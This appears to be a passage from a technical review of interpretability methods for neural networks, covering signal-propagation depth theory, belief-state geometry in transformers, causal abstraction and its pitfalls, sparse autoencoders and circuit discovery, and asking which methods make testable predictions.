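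Also in 2025, Alexandra Bazarova and colleagues used the minimum spanning tree, this time to measure how closely an answer is tied to its prompt. The distance between two tokens is one minus the attention between them, so if 0.9 of an answer token's attention goes to a prompt token, the distance is 0.1. In certain attention heads, answers with a greater total distance along the tree were more often false. This makes sense when the prompt contains the facts, as when a model summarizes a document, but it is less clear why the measure should catch errors the model makes from memory.

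Three simpler methods are the standard baselines for this task. The first is token probability: an answer may be unreliable if the model gave its words a low probability. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes the probabilities anyway. The second is to ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. In 2024, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues turned this into an information measure by grouping answers with the same meaning and computing the entropy of the groups. Ten answers that all agree give 0 bits, and an even split between two meanings gives 1 bit. The method requires generating several answers, and it misses errors that the model repeats consistently.

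The third is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. It is the most similar alternative to the spectral method, which also trains a classifier on labelled answers. A fair comparison would train both on the same labelled examples and test them on other kinds of question, since either could learn to recognize difficult topics instead of false statements.

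## Other interpretability formalisms under the same test

Linear probes come from interpretability research, which has its own formal tools for working out what a network computes. Researchers apply these tools to language models far more often than they apply Φ or transfer entropy, so the tools deserve the same scrutiny. Two other ideas from complexity science set a useful standard, because researchers used them to calculate what a trained network should look like and then checked whether it did.

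### Order, chaos and trainable depth

Networks with very many layers often fail to train. *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) calculated how many layers a network can have before this happens. It built on work by Ben Poole and colleagues, who had shown that wide networks with random weights have an ordered phase and a chaotic one.

In the ordered phase, any two inputs look more and more alike from layer to layer, until the later layers can't tell a 3 from an 8. In the chaotic phase, even two nearly identical images drift apart until they look no more alike than any other pair. Either way, the deep layers lose track of which inputs resembled each other. The calculation goes as follows:

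1. Draw each weight at random with variance σ_w²/N, where N is the number of units in the layer, and each bias (a constant added to a unit's sum) with variance σ_b².
2. After a few layers, the variance of the units' sums settles at a fixed value, q*.
3. If two inputs have correlation c in one layer, their correlation in the next is (σ_w² E[φ(u₁)φ(u₂)] + σ_b²) / q*. Here φ is the activation function, E is an average, and u₁ and u₂ are bell-curve variables with variance q* and correlation c.
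4. Repeating step 3 brings the correlation to a final value, c*. Close to c*, the remaining gap shrinks in every layer by the factor χ = σ_w² E[φ′(u₁)φ′(u₂)], where φ′ is the slope of φ and u₁ and u₂ now have correlation c*.
5. The depth scale is ξ = −1/ln χ. It is the number of layers over which the gap shrinks to about 37% of its size.

| χ | Depth scale ξ (layers) | Six times ξ |
|---|---|---|
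| 0.5 | 1.4 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 57 |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 597 |
| 1 (boundary between order and chaos) | Infinite | Infinite |

Schoenholz and colleagues then trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, with σ_w² between 1 and 4. Networks trained successfully up to a depth of about 6ξ. The researchers took the factor of 6 from one set of runs on digits rather than from the theory, but it also fitted their results for longer training, a different optimizer and the photographs. This puts the theory on the third rung of evidence.

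It reaches the fourth when compared with the usual explanation, that deep networks fail because gradients vanish or explode as they travel back through the layers. Dropout makes it possible to test this explanation against the loss of correlation. Near the boundary between the phases, dropout keeps the size of the gradients stable but makes two copies of the same input drift apart, because it switches off different units for each copy. The theory therefore implies a maximum depth even where gradients are stable. With 1% of units switched off, the limit was about 100 layers, and ξ predicted it well.

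The forecast covers only whether a network can learn its training data, not how well it generalizes. The networks that trained all ended with similar test accuracy (about 98% on digits and 55% on photographs). The original calculation leaves out ReLU units, whose variance may not settle, and covers only fully connected layers. In 2018 Lechao Xiao and colleagues extended it to convolutional image networks and used it to choose starting weights for one with 10,000 layers. That network trained without the shortcut connections that engineers usually add to deep networks.

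*The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021) criticises this literature for never defining "signal propagation". The criticism is fair, but it affects the explanation more than the prediction, because ξ has an exact formula. *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (2023) gives a more precise account by comparing networks to physical systems that have a state they can enter but never leave. In a network, two inputs that have become identical in one layer stay identical in every later layer.

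### Belief states in transformers

Computational mechanics grew out of the study of chaotic systems. It describes what an ideal observer must remember about the past to predict the future as well as possible.

Suppose a source produces a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and keeps repeating this cycle. An observer who joins partway through has to work out which step comes next.

| Tokens seen | Next step is "0" | Next step is "1" | Next step is random | Chance that the next token is 0 |
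|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The three probabilities in the middle make up the observer's belief state, η. When a token x arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new one:

new η = η T(x) / (sum of the entries of η T(x))

T(x) is a table that gives, for each pair of states, the probability that the source produces x and moves from the first state to the second. The last two rows of beliefs give the same odds for the next token but different odds for the one after it, which is always 0 following "0, 1" and is 0 only a quarter of the time following "1, 0".

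In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues predicted that a transformer trained only to guess the next token would represent these beliefs. When the source has three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle. For one such source, Mess3, the possible points form an intricate fractal, so a match would be hard to attribute to chance.

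They trained a small transformer on Mess3 and used linear regression to map its 64 final-layer activations onto the three probabilities. The mapped points formed the fractal. Because a regression with 64 inputs has some freedom to produce a chosen shape, they ran controls. When they paired the activations with the wrong beliefs, every point collapsed to the centre of the triangle. When they fitted the regression on 20% of the data, it worked about as well on the other 80%. The fit was poor early in training and improved gradually.

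Results on Mess3 can't rule out that the network represents only its next-token probabilities, because for that source the probabilities have nearly the same geometry as the beliefs. Shai and colleagues therefore also used a source that produces two random bits followed by their XOR. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. Distances between true beliefs explained 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations, compared with 31% for distances between next-token probabilities.

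Shai and colleagues had to search further for this result. The geometry wasn't in any single layer, including the final one, and appeared only when they joined the activations of all layers. The theory allows for this, since the final layer has to represent only the next-token probabilities, but it doesn't predict which layers will contain the geometry. They also note that they didn't test whether the network uses the beliefs it represents.

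In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) moved from studying what the network represents to studying how it computes those representations. For the Mess3 family, in which a number x sets how often the source changes state, they derived that attention to a token n places back should be proportional to (1 − 3x)ⁿ. At x = 0.15, attention should fall to 55% of its previous value with each step back, and the trained network's attention closely followed this curve.

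At x = 0.4 the factor is −0.2, so the influence of past tokens should alternate between positive and negative. An attention head can't assign negative weights, which implies that one head isn't enough whenever x is above 1/3 and that adding a second should fix the problem. Single-head transformers did predict worse in this range, and adding a second head produced the expected pattern. This is better evidence than the decay curve, because Piotrowski and colleagues had already noticed the decay in trained networks when they derived the formula.

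*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) tested two hypotheses about how a network represents five independent three-state sources combined into a single stream of tokens. Tracking every joint combination of states would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each source separately would take 5 × 2 = 10. After training, 11 dimensions held 95% of the variance in the activations, whereas the joint form would need 135. The main network had only 120 dimensions, too few for the joint form, but networks with 480 gave similar results. When the researchers added noise that made separate tracking inaccurate, networks still went through a stage of using about 10 dimensions before they used more.

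*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the approach to agents that interact. It also explains that the predictions can be so exact because the set of beliefs, its dimension and the update rule all have closed formulas for these sources. Nobody has such formulas for English, and the experiments so far use sources with only a few states.

### Causal abstraction and the freedom of the map

Most interpretability research tries to explain networks that have already been trained. Causal abstraction is a way to test one kind of explanation, the claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm.

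In a standard example, the input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. A plausible algorithm first works out whether the left pair matches and stores the result, L. For the input A A B C, the left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the answer is no. Replacing L with its value from the input D E F F, whose left pair doesn't match, changes the answer to yes, because the algorithm then treats both pairs as non-matching.

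An interchange intervention does the same to the network. The researcher runs the network on both inputs, copies the activations thought to hold L from one run into the other, and checks whether the network's answer changes to yes. Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

A single neuron rarely holds L, so distributed alignment search trains an alignment map that re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates, a subset of which holds L. The map is usually a rotation, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one.

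Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction the test becomes almost empty. Under mild assumptions, some map aligns any algorithm with any network that gives the same answers. In outline:

1. Different inputs produce different activations, so a flexible enough map can recover the whole input from a layer.
2. The map can then calculate L, whether or not the network ever did.
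3. For any answer the algorithm requires after a swap, some activation makes the network's remaining layers give it, and the map can choose that activation.

The theorem assumes a network that can do the task, but the experiments also found alignment in networks that could not. With nonlinear maps, interchange accuracy exceeded 80% on the matching task in networks with random weights. It reached 100% in randomly initialized language models on a task that required working out who receives a gift in a short story. Two trained models too small to learn the gift task also aligned with the algorithm. Because untrained networks can score perfectly on this measure, a perfect score does not show what a network learned in training.

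Linear maps did better. In a model with 410 million weights, their accuracy on the gift task rose during training and became nearly perfect only at the end. But the model's own accuracy rose at roughly the same pace and is much easier to measure.

Defenders of causal abstraction accept the theorem but say it concerns too weak a requirement. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) grants that any successful map lets a researcher control the network, but argues that a good explanation must also predict what the network will do with new inputs. Experiments by Sutter and colleagues support this distinction, because a map they tested had low accuracy on stories with names it hadn't seen in training.

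Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, located variables such as L in language models and used them to predict whether an answer would be correct. For example, a model that can tell whether a price lies between two limits may fail to do so when the price is in Turkish lira. One method checks whether the model's internal variable responds to swaps as it would in the algorithm. The other predicts correctness from the variable's value.

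On unfamiliar inputs, both methods predicted correctness better than features chosen without regard to their causal role. This is evidence on the third and fourth rungs about predicting individual failures, which few complexity-science measures have been tested on.

Some of the danger remains even when the map is restricted. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that linear maps, and under stricter conditions even rotations, can join two unrelated directions and make them look like one mechanism. Suppose a layer holds two numbers, a and s. The first, a, is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and later layers ignore it. The second, s, controls the verb, with "is" for negative values and "are" for positive ones. A 45-degree rotation replaces a and s with their sum and difference, apart from a scaling factor.

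| | a | s | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man" | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| "The woman" | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| "The man", with the sum copied from "The woman" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The swap makes s positive, so the network now predicts "are". Gender seems to control whether the verb is plural, although the network never uses a.

Sutter and colleagues found this effect in a real language model, using a rotation followed by a linear map of two dimensions. The effect also appeared in a more worrying case, when they tested a proposal that language models add as people do, carrying a 1 from the units to the tens in sums such as 27 + 64. Using the map, they found a "carry" in Llama 3.1 8B that changed sums as predicted. But removing those two dimensions lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread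 of 0.13 points, so the loss from removing the carry was detectable but tiny. The same signal could also be made to shift answers by amounts other than 10, which no carrying algorithm would do.

Networks can compensate for a missing part, so the small drop doesn't prove that the "carry" was unused. In an earlier dispute over a similar illusion, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued that an intervention isn't wrong merely because it passes through directions the network normally ignores. Still, a high interchange score now needs other evidence to support it, even when the map is nearly a rotation.

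### Sparse autoencoders against probes and random features

Causal abstraction needs an algorithm to test. A sparse autoencoder starts without one. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, with nearly all the f's equal to 0

Each direction d is a feature, and people or language models label it by looking at the texts on which its f is large. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and few active features, but it does not reward finding features that the original model uses.

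If sparse autoencoder features match a model's own concepts, a classifier built on a few of them should outperform a linear probe, especially when labelled examples are scarce or noisy. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested this on a large collection of classification tasks. Classifiers built on autoencoder features did better on some tasks, but adding them to a toolkit of ordinary probes didn't consistently improve the results. In the same year, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that linear probes recognized unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests better than probes built on autoencoder features, and they gave autoencoder research a lower priority.

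Results on the fifth rung are no better. AxBench, a 2025 comparison by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, tested ways of making a model's text express a chosen concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any method that altered activations, and autoencoders weren't competitive.

In checks against random weights, randomized models often scored about as well as trained ones, so Heap and colleagues recommended that researchers run this baseline routinely and treat the usual quality scores as useful but insufficient. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomizes the autoencoder instead of the model, freezing part of it at random values and training the rest. Fully trained autoencoders rebuilt activations significantly better than partly frozen ones in all 30 comparisons, but they were significantly better at classification with a single feature in only 21 and at editing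 the model's behaviour in only 20.

With three runs per variant, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two methods are equal. But the pattern suggests that training improves what the loss rewards more reliably than what researchers want. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also lists features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change with the random seed used in training.

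In the most persuasive reply, Kenny Peng and colleagues (2025) argue that these comparisons test autoencoders on the wrong task. A linear probe needs labelled examples of a concept, so it works only for concepts someone has already thought of, whereas an autoencoder can suggest new ones. On this view, an autoencoder's features are hypotheses that deserve credit when a later test, with its own baseline, confirms them.

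### Circuit discovery

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that is supposed to be enough to produce one behaviour. To test this, researchers disable the rest of the network, usually by replacing its activations with those from an altered prompt, and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

To choose which connections to keep, attribution patching extends gradient-based importance from attention heads to connections:

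score of a connection ≈ (sender's activation on the altered prompt − its activation on the original) × slope of performance with respect to the receiver's input

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Aaron Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, compared methods for finding circuits on four tasks and five models. Its main score is the average gap in performance between the full model and circuits of many sizes, so 0 is ideal. Randomly chosen connections scored roughly 0.7, and the best methods often scored below 0.1. The best included versions of attribution patching and methods that learn which connections to keep.

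That clearly beats random choice, and Mueller and colleagues take it as a sign of real progress in the field. The result also favours gradients, the baseline that most studies of synergy and transfer entropy left out.

The other half of the benchmark scores methods for locating variables such as the carry in an addition problem. Distributed alignment search did best, and autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons. In a follow-up competition that year, entrants raised the scores with nonlinear maps. Given the theorem on unrestricted maps, these gains are hard to interpret unless the same maps fail on untrained networks.

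A low gap shows that a circuit reproduces a behaviour on prompts like those used to find it. The circuit may not be the only one that does so, since Maxime Méloux and colleagues demonstrated in 2025 that several different explanations can pass the same tests on one network. A low gap also doesn't show what the model will do with a new kind of prompt.

Researchers at Anthropic have given the strongest answer to this last point. In 2025 they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The circuit seemed to identify Texas first and then its capital, which implies that replacing "Texas" with "California" inside the model should change the answer from Austin to Sacramento. When they made the replacement, the answer changed as predicted. The prediction is specific enough for the fifth rung. However, the researchers said that their method gave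 satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### What separates prediction from description

Making a prediction before the experiment protects against hindsight. Schoenholz and colleagues could have been wrong about dropout, and the 2026 experiment could have found well over 100 dimensions instead of 11. The progress measures of Nanda and colleagues describe grokking very well, but they can't be used to forecast anything because they were derived from the finished network. A correct advance prediction doesn't always make a measure useful, though. Albantakis and colleagues correctly expected Φ to matter more in tasks that demand more memory, but a count of concepts tracked fitness better in every task. A method can also be useful without an advance prediction, as linear probes forecast new cases well even though nobody predicts which direction they will find.

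It also helps to name a target. The theory of random networks predicts trainable depth, and Huang and colleagues forecast whether a given answer is right, so anyone can count the errors. Ψ and effective information have no target, so researchers can choose whichever aspect of performance fits. Even a precise target doesn't guarantee a useful result, since the search for the "carry" in Llama had a very precise one and still found something that addition barely depends on. Autoencoders have no target and may be most valuable for that reason, as long as someone tests what they suggest.

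Interventions deserve less automatic trust than they usually get. Parasite features pass interchange tests, and so do random networks when the map is flexible. Forecasting also doesn't strictly need interventions. The attention heads that Li and colleagues studied predicted which rule a network had learned, even where disabling them had the opposite of the expected effect. The most convincing interventions changed the training conditions, as with dropout or a second attention head, so there was no trained map that could perform the computation in the network's place. Even these interventions need a matched control. The experiments on synergistic heads lacked one, so layer depth could explain their result.

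The two groups differ most sharply in their number of free choices. The depth forecast has one fitted number, the 6, which the researchers reused without adjustment. Information-plane studies depend on bins, synergy on a redundancy function, and causal abstraction on a class of maps, and in each case a different choice can reverse the finding. But having few free choices doesn't guarantee good predictions. Weight norm involves almost no choices, and it ranked the varied classifiers of Jiang and colleagues barely better than chance. Distributed alignment search fits thousands of numbers, yet the variables it finds can still predict failures. Those forecasts are credible because Huang and colleagues checked them on kinds of input not used in the fitting.
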